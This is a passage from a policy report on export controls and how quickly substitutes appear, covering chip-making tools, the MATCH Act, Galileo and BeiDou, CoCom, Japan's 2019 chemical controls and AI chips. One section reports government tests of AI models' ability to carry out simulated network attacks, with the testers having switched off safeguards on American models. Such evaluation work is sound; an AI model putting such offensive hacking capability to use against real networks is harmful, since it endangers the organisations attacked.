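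Part of the tripling also comes from changes to the lists. Yangtze Memory, for instance, joined the Entity List in December 2022, so a foreign toolmaker that sold it the same amount every year would show a jump in "restricted" sales in 2023.

American firms found other Chinese customers. Lam's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, but its sales to all companies listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion, because many had not yet been listed when they bought. The House Select Committee on the CCP suspects that the companies listed later were standing in for those listed earlier. Two of the American toolmakers earned 20 per cent of their 2024 revenue from this wider group, and ASML and Tokyo Electron earned 19 per cent. By this measure, the American firms sold as heavily as their foreign rivals to the companies that concerned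 the US government.

The committee wants stricter controls across the whole of China, and its figures suggest that controls on named entities are easy to get round. The Dutch government joined in the controls in late 2023 by stopping exports to China of ASML's three best immersion machines. By the committee's figures, Chinese orders for the two newest models fell to zero in 2024, while orders for the next model down nearly tripled. That older model can still make 7-nanometre chips, though apparently with many more rejects. The Dutch control worked on the machines it covered, but buyers immediately turned to an older one from the same company. China bought 26 per cent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2024.

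### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress have proposed the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close this gap. It would restrict sales and servicing of immersion machines and give allies 150 days to align their own controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). The act would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk (IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026)).

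Supporters attached the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes by the end of the year. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the proposal was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. He still expected enough support in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chip technology. The Dutch trade minister was due in Washington that week to argue against the bill.

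Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", but he also offered closer coordination with Washington. The Dutch government's main objection is that the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, so money is presumably a concern too.

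Washington could probably make the threat effective. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that the foreign direct product rule can legally cover any foreign chip-making machine, because they all contain chips made with American technology. Japan and the Netherlands are exempt only because Washington chose to exempt them. European satellite makers spent years removing American parts and still missed some. To escape the rule, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, would have to find chips from factories that use no American tools, which would be far harder.

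Chinese factories bought heavily when they expected Dutch and Japanese controls in 2023. A published 150-day deadline could lead them to do so again, because they would know exactly how long they had.

### Galileo and BeiDou

The American military runs GPS, a satellite navigation system, and provides the civilian signal for free. Until May 2000, it deliberately made that signal less accurate. Any country that used GPS for its aircraft, ships or weapons therefore depended on the United States continuing to provide it. Europe and China both built their own systems, although neither had lost the civilian signal altogether.

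The European Commission proposed Galileo in February 1999, and European governments approved its development in 2002. The first test satellite flew in December 2005 and the first services began in December 2016, nearly 18 years after the proposal. The Commission openly cited dependence on the United States as one reason for the project. American pressure probably made that argument more persuasive. In December 2001 the US deputy defence secretary wrote to NATO governments objecting to Galileo's planned signals.

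But the Commission also wanted work for European space companies, a share of the market for receivers, and a civilian system that could guarantee service. It is hard to say how much each motive contributed. In 2000 President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal, which removed the most obvious practical complaint, but governments went ahead with Galileo anyway. Private companies were supposed to pay for much of the system, but that plan collapsed in 2007 and the EU paid instead. A mainly commercial project would probably have ended then.

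Chinese engineers proposed a two-satellite navigation system in 1983, and the government began the BeiDou programme in 1994. A popular story instead traces BeiDou to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and supposedly lost track of some of them because the United States had interfered with GPS. The story comes from a retired Chinese officer who told it years later, and it has not been publicly confirmed. If the incident happened, it can only have made an existing programme more urgent. China's army would have wanted its own navigation system in any case, because it might one day fight the United States.

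China launched its first two BeiDou satellites in 2000, offered a regional service in 2012 and completed a global one in 2020. It also joined Galileo as a paying partner in 2003, but the Europeans kept it out of the encrypted service for governments.

Neither system replaced GPS, but the United States lost the ability to leave Europe or China without navigation. A count of GPS users would not show this loss, because most phones now use several systems at once, since more satellites give a better position. In the terms used earlier, *s* rose almost to *v* while GPS stayed as popular as ever.

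The United States did get one concession from Europe. In 2004 the EU agreed to move Galileo's encrypted signal away from the American military signal, so that American forces could jam Galileo's in a war without jamming their own. Galileo had no satellites in orbit yet, so the change was fairly cheap.

### The AI models that disappeared in June 2026

In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for everyone, which gave allies a much more direct reason to worry than GPS had. The department was apparently concerned about the models' ability to find security flaws. Anthropic had reported that a preview of its best model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. The same ability helps defenders, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the allied businesses and government bodies that lost access had no contractual remedy.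 According to a law firm's note that they cite, the department did authorise release to specific trusted partners.

Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can achieve only part of what people call sovereign AI. A country can run models on its own hardware and control its own data, but most would struggle to train a model as good as the best, because the cost of doing so has been growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year. If a government took three years to raise enough money to train today's best model, it would by then need between 8 and 43 times as much to train the best one. Europe could take 18 years over Galileo, its satellite navigation system, because that technology changed slowly. The United States and China also control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for the most advanced AI models.

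A cheaper precaution is to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest of these are mostly Chinese. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times. In a separate test, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on about half of the 41 tasks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller difference.

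Losing access to the American models would still hurt an ally's most demanding security work, but an open model may be good enough for many other tasks. Nobody can take back a copy that a government has already downloaded, but the next version would have to come from China, the country Washington least wants its allies to depend on. Woodward and Rogoyski describe keeping an open model as a precaution that is both more capable and more politically exposed than people assume.

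They also recommend that allies share computing facilities and negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee would cost much less than a national model and would raise *q*, the buyer's confidence that cooperation will secure supply. But it would have to bind the government as well as the company, because Anthropic withdrew the models under a government order.

### CoCom

The longest-running system of joint controls was CoCom, the Cold War embargo committee of the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a September 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, examines what it achieved. Members met in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods, including computers, telecoms equipment and metalworking machinery. They had no treaty and relied on what they called a gentlemen's agreement.

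Estimates of the embargo's effect are modest. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export control work, judged in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Philip Hanson, in what the article calls the authoritative study of Soviet access to Western technology, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. But soon after Mountain's estimate, the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits.

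CoCom lasted 45 years, but its controls didn't necessarily keep any particular technology out of Soviet hands for that long. The Soviet Union obtained a good deal through smuggling, espionage and purchases in third countries. Companies in member countries also broke the rules. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, and by 1987 American analysts had discovered quieter propellers on Soviet submarines.

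*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet Union stayed behind mainly because its economy was bad at using the technology it obtained. That makes CoCom a poor guide to how long a joint control on China would last. Chinese companies are much better at learning from foreign machines and improving on them, so the same quantity of smuggled goods would help them more.

The lists of controlled technology also tended to grow, because civilian and military technology overlapped, presidents wanted to punish Soviet behaviour, and American politicians gained little from looking soft. In 1976 a Pentagon report argued that manufacturing know-how mattered more than finished products. It even favoured controlling ordinary computers, on the grounds that their widespread use would improve Soviet "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. Each extension put more of allied companies' sales at risk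 and gave customs officers more to check.

When allies refused to cooperate, Washington sometimes tried to apply its rules to their companies. In June 1982 the Reagan administration barred European subsidiaries and licensees of American firms from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy resisted, and some ordered their companies to honour the contracts. Washington withdrew the measure that November. The MATCH Act relies on much the same pressure, but against allies that do more business with the target country. *Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts that cooperation will be more difficult now, because China threatens America's partners less directly than the Soviet Union did and buys far more from them.

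### Whether joint control slows substitution

Russia offers a rough comparison, because Western governments imposed joint sanctions on it in 2022, around the time the American chip controls on China were expanding. Bonnet and colleagues ran their analysis for Russia too and found that the non-American exporters in the study, most of which had joined the sanctions, cut their sales of controlled chips to Russia by about 93 per cent and of controlled equipment by more than 99 per cent. Many of the same countries were selling much more equipment to China.

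Bonnet and colleagues warn that other sanctions on Russia account for some of this, and many companies were leaving the country anyway. The figures also omit exports from China, which did not join the sanctions. They are good evidence that joint action can stop allied firms from selling directly, but they don't measure how much Russia bought elsewhere.

Once allied firms stop selling, the buyer has to rely on its own industry, which gains customers. Joint control can therefore speed up development of the domestic substitute and still leave the controllers with more leverage for some years. Suppose the controlled machine is worth 100 a year to a Chinese factory, a rival foreign machine 90 and a Chinese one 30. The Chinese machine's value rises by 5 each year if the factory can buy the rival machine, and by 10 if it can't.

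| Years after the control | Leverage if one country acts alone | Leverage if all foreign suppliers join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 70 |
| 3 | 10 | 40 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 |

A country acting alone has very little leverage from the start, because the factory buys the rival machine instead. Joint control gives the suppliers six years in which they could demand more, but it also makes the Chinese machine improve twice as fast. The Chinese machine matches the controlled one by the seventh year, whereas it would take 14 years if only one country acted.

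How long joint control gives more leverage than acting alone depends heavily on how good Chinese machines are at the start. Lithography resembles the example, because Chinese machines are far behind and there are few other suppliers to persuade. In polishing and some kinds of etching, Chinese machines are already good enough for large factories to buy. If the Chinese machine in the example started at 70 instead of 30, joint control would give more leverage than acting alone, but only for two years.

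## How fast substitutes arrive: the cases compared

How long a control gives leverage depends on how quickly the substitute improves, which a worked example has to assume. The satellite, encryption and chip-making histories show how quickly some real substitutes improved, but writers measure that speed in different ways. They may call the same control a quick failure or a lasting success, depending on whether they count the years until a rival product appears in a brochure or until it takes half the market.

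### Five clocks

Each of these clocks starts when the control takes effect, and each stops at a different event:

- **Marketing:** a seller outside the controller's reach offers an alternative.
- **Sale:** a customer buys it or, where contracts are secret, starts using it.
- **Half the market:** substitutes account for half of what the affected buyers purchase.
- **Equal performance:** the substitute does the job as well as the controlled good then on sale.
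- **Repeal:** the government lifts the control.

The equal-performance clock tracks *v* − *s* most closely, but it is the hardest to measure. A substitute has to match the current version of the controlled good, because one that matches the version sold when the control began may still be far behind. The repeal clock is the weakest measure of substitution, since governments lift controls for many reasons. None of the clocks measures how much sooner the substitute arrived *because* of the control.

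| Clock | Satellites, from March 1999 | Encryption, from December 1996 | Polishing and etching tools, from October 2022 | EUV lithography, from July 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 0 years for European models, 3 for "ITAR-free" ones | 0 years | 0 years | Nothing after 7 years |
| Sale | 0 years for European models, 6 to the first "ITAR-free" launch | 0 years | 0 years | Nothing after 7 years |
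| Half the market | No usable data | No usable data | Not by the end of 2025 | Not yet |
| Equal performance | About 0 years | No usable data | No usable data | Not yet |
| Repeal | 15 years, but not for China | 2 years for key recovery, 3 for key length | Still in force | Still in force |

Some of these gaps are permanent. Published estimates disagree about whether American satellite makers' market share ever fell below half, and nobody could say how large the encryption market was. Chipmakers know how often their Chinese machines break down and how many wafers the machines spoil, but they don't publish the figures. The dates in the "ITAR-free" entries show only when the satellite was marketed that way, because it turned out to contain American chips.

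The starting dates are also debatable. For example, counting from the ZTE ban of April 2018 would add four and a half years to the figures for polishing and etching tools.

A zero means the alternative already existed, so the control can't have created it. Three of the four columns begin with zeros. The only new product with a complete record is Alcatel's satellite, and even that was a modified version of an existing model.

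### From 25 to 35 per cent

Substitutes have not yet taken half the market for chip-making tools, so people extrapolate to estimate how long that would take. New products often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the ratio of new products to old ones grows by the same factor every year.

Take the best-known figure, a rise in the Chinese share of tools from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025:

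1. At 25 per cent, the ratio of Chinese to foreign tools is 25/75, or 0.333.
2. At 35 per cent it is 35/65, or 0.538.
3. The ratio therefore grew by a factor of 0.538/0.333, or 1.615, in one year.
4. At 50 per cent the ratio is 1. Getting from 0.538 to 1 takes ln(1/0.538) ÷ ln(1.615) = 0.619 ÷ 0.480, or about 1.3 years.

Progress in the same industry looks much slower when measured by world sales. In *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions*, Castellano reports that six leading Chinese toolmakers had 5.6 per cent of the world market in 2024 and 6.5 per cent in 2025. The ratio of their share to the rest of the market's rose from 0.0593 to 0.0695, a factor of 1.172. At that pace, it would take about 17 years to reach 1 (2.666 ÷ 0.159, using natural logs).

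Neither pair of inputs is reliable. The 25 and 35 per cent figures are based on the number of machines, and Chinese firms' share of spending is much lower. Castellano also reports a rise from 25 to 35 per cent in domestic firms' share of China's purchases, but dates it to 2021–2025. Castellano's figure of $41.4 billion for the world market must be wrong, because the same article gives ASML alone revenue of $27.6 billion. The 6.5 per cent share is still plausible. If Chinese firms won 21 per cent of China's spending, as Bernstein estimates, and China accounts for 37 per cent of the world's, they would have just under 8 per cent of world sales.

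Applying the same calculation to other published figures gives a wide spread:

| What the figure measures | Change | Further years to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in Chinese factories (JW Insights, in ETNews) | 25% to 35%, 2024–25 | 1.3 |
| China's purchases (Castellano) | 25% to 35%, 2021–25 | 5 |
| China's spending (Bernstein) | 16% to 21%, 2024–25 | 4 |
| China's spending (Yole Group) | 8% to 23.2%, 2021–25 | 4 |
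| China's spending on wafer-processing tools (MIR, in Xinzhixun) | 10% to 21%, 2021–25 | 6 |
| China's spending (Soochow Securities) | 13% to 22%, 2017–25 | 16 |
| World sales (Castellano) | 5.6% to 6.5%, 2024–25 | 17 |
| World sales (Castellano) | 1.2% to 6.5%, 2021–25 | 6 |

The last two rows use the same article and end point, but starting in 2021 cuts the estimated time to reach half the world market from 17 years to 6. That is also an odd target for companies that sell mostly at home. If they sold only in China, their world share could not exceed 37 per cent, which is China's share of world purchases. On that assumption, 5.6 and 6.5 per cent of world sales equal about 15 and 18 per cent of Chinese sales, and the companies would take about nine years to reach half the Chinese market.

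Two data points can't determine an S-curve, because it has three unknowns: its steepness, the date of its midpoint and its ceiling. The calculation above assumes that Chinese tools will eventually take the whole market. A curve with a ceiling of 60 per cent also passes through 25 and 35 per cent, but it takes 1.9 years to reach 50 per cent and then flattens towards its ceiling. Small errors in the data also matter. If the true figures were 27 and 33 per cent, the original calculation would give 2.5 years.

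A longer series helps only if the past pace continues. Extending the curve of Yole Group's figures for 2021 to 2025 would put the Chinese share at 59 per cent in 2030, but Yole itself forecasts 39 per cent. Some of the recent shift is certainly real. TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026) reports that in the year to March 2026 the five companies' combined sales to China fell for the first time, although customers who had stockpiled machines would have bought fewer anyway.

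The average also combines tools whose Chinese shares are growing at very different rates. According to MIR figures reported in Xinzhixun, the Chinese share of etching tools rose from 10 to 37 per cent between 2021 and 2025, while the share of cleaning tools rose from 23 to 30 per cent. On the same kind of curve, the share would reach half in a little over a year for etching tools and in more than nine years for cleaning tools.

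Lithography machines matter most for leverage but barely affect the localisation rate when machines are counted. Castellano estimates that a factory processing 50,000 wafers a month at the 28-nanometre generation needs 10 immersion lithography machines, 125 etchers and 200 deposition machines. If all the etchers and deposition machines were Chinese, 97 per cent of these machines would be local, but the factory still couldn't print a chip without the ten foreign ones. The last tenth of the market may therefore provide most of the leverage. The localisation rate could rise for years without reducing that leverage much, and a few good Chinese lithography machines could then remove most of it while barely raising the rate.

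### Supercomputers without Intel

In February 2015 the Commerce Department stopped four Chinese supercomputing organisations from receiving Intel technology, citing concerns about nuclear research (Dongarra, *International HPC Activities*, 2016 presentation). Sixteen months later Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese machine with Chinese processors, became the fastest in the world. The case is weaker evidence of a control backfiring than the timing suggests. The embargo "probably didn't impact" TaihuLight's timetable, because the machine was already due to get Chinese processors, according to Feldman (*China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, 2016). The organisation that built it had used an earlier version of those processors in a smaller machine, which went into service in 2011.

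Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, was the machine that lost its Intel chips. Its developers had planned to install Intel's newest accelerators, chips that speed up heavy calculations, but had to design their own, the Matrix-2000. Feldman (2017) described the design that September in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*. The upgraded machine was in the world rankings by June 2018, and TOP500 (2018) recorded a rise in its speed from 33.9 to 61.4 petaflops (million billion calculations a second). The substitute therefore went into use a little over three years after the refusal. Feldman thought the Intel upgrade would probably have come well before Sunway, so the refusal seems to have delayed Tianhe-2's upgrade by at least two years.

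The Matrix-2000 had more than twice the peak speed of the 2013 Intel part it replaced, but only about 70 per cent of the speed of the Intel part its developers could not buy. The machine that used it also kept its Intel main processors. TOP500's *Highlights* (2018) lists the Matrix-2000 in only one of the world's 500 fastest machines, while Intel supplied the main processors in 95 per cent of them. The list is worldwide, so it doesn't measure how far the four barred organisations replaced Intel, but the new chip clearly hadn't won customers elsewhere.

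Sunway shows how hard it is to judge whether a substitute performs equally well, because it was the best computer in the world for some tasks and a poor substitute on others. It reached 74 per cent of its theoretical speed on the usual ranking test but 0.3 per cent on another. By Dongarra's figures, its processors could exchange data with memory at less than a third of the rate of Intel's newest chip. Ten people adapted a climate program for the machine, and the program grew from 20,000 lines of code to 100,000.

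### Three chemicals for South Korea

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials that chipmakers need: hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning, photoresist (the light-sensitive coating on a wafer) and fluorinated polyimide. Japan said South Korea had handled sensitive goods improperly. News reports linked the measure to South Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour.

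Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared these exports with Japan's exports of similar products and its exports to other countries. Hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by 96.8 per cent in the first quarter, and South Korea's imports from Taiwan and the United States rose. They found no large fall in exports of the other two materials, partly because the controls covered only a fraction of each trade category. The controlled photoresist, used for EUV lithography, made up less than 1 per cent of its category by weight.

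A substitute for that photoresist appeared almost at once. The value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose about tenfold in the same quarter, mainly because the price per kilogram jumped, which suggests a switch to the expensive EUV kind. Samsung was reportedly buying it from a joint venture between a Belgian research institute and the Japanese company JSR. Japan's government had lost control of those sales, although JSR was still supplying the technology.

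South Korean firms then learned to make more of the hydrogen fluoride themselves. Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate* reports that Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from 32.2 to 7.7 per cent by about the time the controls ended, while its share of polyimide imports fell only from 42.9 to 33.3 per cent. South Korea's reliance on Japan for photoresist fell slowly, from 93.2 per cent in 2018 to 65.4 per cent in 2024 (SemiMedia, 2025).

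Japan repealed its export controls after 44 months, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea*, 2023). In return, Seoul withdrew its World Trade Organization complaint about the controls. The repeal took effect on 23 March 2023 through a notice from METI, Japan's trade ministry, when South Korea was still buying most of its photoresist from Japan.

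### Rare earths and spinning machines

In 2010 China mined about 97 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and catalysts. It cut its export quotas that July, and in September it reportedly stopped shipments to Japan during a dispute over islands. Prices soared and then collapsed as buyers found ways to use less. Lynas, an Australian company that already had a mine under development, was refining in Malaysia by early 2013 with Japanese financial support. China dropped its quotas in January 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, and Molycorp, the main American producer, went bankrupt later that year.

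China kept most of the world's refining and magnet-making, and in 2025, after fifteen years, it could still use magnets to bargain with Washington. A new mine had started supplying the market in less than three years, and in 2015 observers could reasonably have concluded that the restrictions had failed.

Britain's bans on exporting textile machinery lasted much longer. Parliament extended them to cotton and linen machines in 1774. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, emigrated in 1789 with the design memorized and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, sixteen years after the law. Britain did not repeal its ban until 1843, and it still had the world's leading cotton industry then. A working copy abroad was therefore a very early sign that Britain would lose its lead, which took generations.

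### Are the famous cases typical?

Cases like these become famous when something surprising happens, such as a Chinese computer topping a ranking. If a control works and the buyer does without, there is no product launch to write about. Companies that lose sales to controls also help fund research on the subject, including the most quoted satellite figures and the best-known count of foreign encryption products.

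Suppose governments impose 20 controls and 5 of them, or a quarter, quickly produce substitutes. If researchers write about 4 of those 5 but only 3 of the other 15, a reader of the literature will find quick substitutes in 4 of 7 cases and think that controls fail more than half the time.

Selection can also bias the comparison in the other direction. Governments mostly restrict the technologies that are hardest to copy, so those controls would look durable in any case.

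Comparisons are more useful when they start with a control and follow everything it covered. The South Korean case shows why. Hydrogen fluoride supports the claim that substitutes arrive quickly, but photoresist, which came under the same control on the same day, does not. Polishing and lithography tools offer a similar comparison in chip-making. A better study would take every item a government added to its control list in a given year, including those that attracted little attention, and trace each for a couple of decades.

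### What goes with speed

How fast a substitute arrives depends most on whether a rival already sells the product. Satellite orders moved within a year, and the Belgian photoresist arrived within a quarter. In both cases the buyer only had to change suppliers.

Substitutes also arrive faster when people can copy the knowledge behind a technology, though some knowledge takes longer to copy. An encryption program can cross a border in minutes, while Slater had to build his machines from memory. Copying helps much less with EUV lithography because it depends on a long supply chain.

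State money alone has a poor record. CSIS found that it did little for Chinese toolmakers until fear of a cut-off, and later government quotas, gave them a large protected market. The Matrix-2000 had a state-backed developer but hardly any customers. Public money may matter more for keeping a new supplier in business after the crisis passes, as Japanese support helped do for Lynas.

Substitutes also catch up sooner when the controlled technology improves slowly. Hydrogen fluoride of a given purity is as useful now as it was in 2019. By contrast, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the computing speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 to 1.67 years, depending on the type of calculation. At that rate, a rival that takes three years to match one of these chips would then face a chip 3.5 to 4.3 times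 as fast.

With so few cases, it isn't possible to give each feature a separate weight, especially as China usually supplies both the money and the market. The ranges are therefore wide:

| Starting position | Time to first sale or use | Time to half the market |
|---|---|---|
| A comparable product is already on sale | Under 1 year | Possibly 1 to 4 years, rarely measured |
| A design or project exists, but needs adapting or expanding | 2 to 6 years | About 7 to 19 years for Chinese chip tools |
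| Engineers must develop the product and its supply chain | More than 7 years, perhaps 20 | Unknown |

The range of 7 to 19 years starts in October 2022 and includes the 4 to 16 further years that the spending figures imply. It covers chip-making tools as a group, so lithography could take longer even if the group reaches half on time.

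## AI chips: is the gap in compute closing?

Chinese companies make more AI chips every year, and by one projection they will supply half of China's market in 2026. Yet Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, produces only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and that percentage is probably falling. Chinese AI developers also use many American chips, either smuggled into China or rented abroad. The compute gap, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, therefore depends both on how Washington enforces its export controls and on what Chinese factories can make.

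### From the A100 to rented chips

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped exports to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020. BIS stated in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the purpose was to restrict exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts". Nvidia then designed slightly different chips for China that stayed within the limits. In October 2023 BIS changed the performance thresholds and began requiring a licence to sell controlled chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*).

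After that, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy the chips for a data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner without one. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network did not count as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

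In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. A year later, BIS confirmed in guidance that Chinese-headquartered companies still needed licences for chips outside China (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026).

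The biggest relaxation was for Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best American AI chip China could buy. The Trump administration announced on 8 December 2025 that it would allow sales. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review from 15 January 2026, if the seller met conditions on supply, testing and security. One condition capped total shipments to China at half of what had gone to US customers.

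The best-known forecast of what the sales would do was written before the rule came out. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire (2025) calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. To sell that many under the cap, Nvidia would have to ship six million H200s to American customers. It made about 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2025, and about four-fifths of them were newer models. Three million was therefore never realistic under the rule, even before Beijing discouraged its companies from buying.

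Washington addressed the rental of chips last. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that a government agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to the practice. A new rule took effect on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and BIS issued it. BIS (2026) described its aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments.

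Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS set the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre can provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 760 H200s before the requirement applies. When McGuire wrote, the largest data centre in the world held the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s.

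Linked data centres count as one, so an owner can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-headquartered buyers. It also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

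Companies reacted quickly. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. But they point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

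### Lithography, yield and memory

To make an AI chip at home, a Chinese company has to produce the logic chip that does the computing, obtain fast memory, and package the two together. In *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, consider producing the logic chip the hardest of the three steps.

SMIC has no EUV lithography machines, so it has to print Huawei's logic chips on older immersion machines, with repeated exposures. Fedasiuk and Torres write that a 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and that about a dozen of its layers need two to four exposures each. They estimate that a Chinese factory uses its machines for 1.5 to 2 times as many hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

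The extra exposures also reduce the yield, the proportion of chips that work. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20 per cent. If the cost figure is per wafer, it greatly understates the extra cost of each working chip. If four-fifths of TSMC's chips work, SMIC, at a 20 per cent yield, would need four times as many wafers to make the same number of working chips, and each would cost about six times as much. A government that badly wants the chips may pay that, but the factory would still get only a quarter as many working chips from each wafer.

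Memory is a separate constraint. High-bandwidth memory, made of memory chips stacked beside the processor, supplies data much faster than ordinary memory. The United States imposed export controls on it in December 2024. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) in 2025, but could finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked memory. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips contains two dies, so 1.5 million dies would have been enough for 750,000 chips. If the estimate is right, the memory shortage cut output by at least 60 per cent, and more lithography machines would not have helped that year.

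That estimate may have been too low. Fedasiuk and Torres cite reported shipments of 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, although some may have been older models with a single die. Other estimates for the same year include 200,000 from the Commerce Department and 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. None of these figures is a good measure of Chinese manufacturing, because most of the 2025 chips used dies made by TSMC. McGuire estimates that TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of American rules.

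These limits also show in the quality of the chips. According to Huawei's published plans, the Ascend 950 models due in 2026 have less processing power than the 910C, and Huawei will not have a chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027. McGuire suggests SMIC may be struggling to make what TSMC used to make. By his calculation, Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and will be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's testimony from June 2026, puts the ratio that month at between five and eight to one. It repeats the figure of 17, also based on published plans, so it is hardly independent confirmation. Companies do not always keep to such plans, but the Ascend 950PR had been on sale for three months by June 2026 and was still behind Nvidia's H100 of 2022.

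### How much the older machines could produce

Fedasiuk and Torres estimate China's capacity at 1 to 2 per cent of the American-led chip industry's, and so accept that the controls have worked so far. But they worry that China can buy enough older lithography machines to make up for its lack of precision. ASML sold 129 of the relevant immersion machines worldwide in 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres assume that China bought 70 per cent of them, or about 90, and estimate that these alone could process several million 7-nanometre wafers a year.

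The arithmetic behind that estimate is roughly as follows:

1. At 275 wafers an hour, a machine that never stops can make 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year.
2. Ninety machines can make about 216 million passes.
3. A dozen critical layers with two to four exposures each need 24 to 48 passes per wafer.
4. Dividing 216 million by 48 and by 24 gives 4.5 million to 9 million wafers.

That figure is an upper limit, because machines stop for repairs and factories also use immersion machines for less demanding layers. But even a much smaller number would be more than Huawei could use for now. A million wafers a year, with 60 large dies per wafer and a fifth of them working, would give Huawei 12 million good dies, compared with its target of 1.6 million for 2026.

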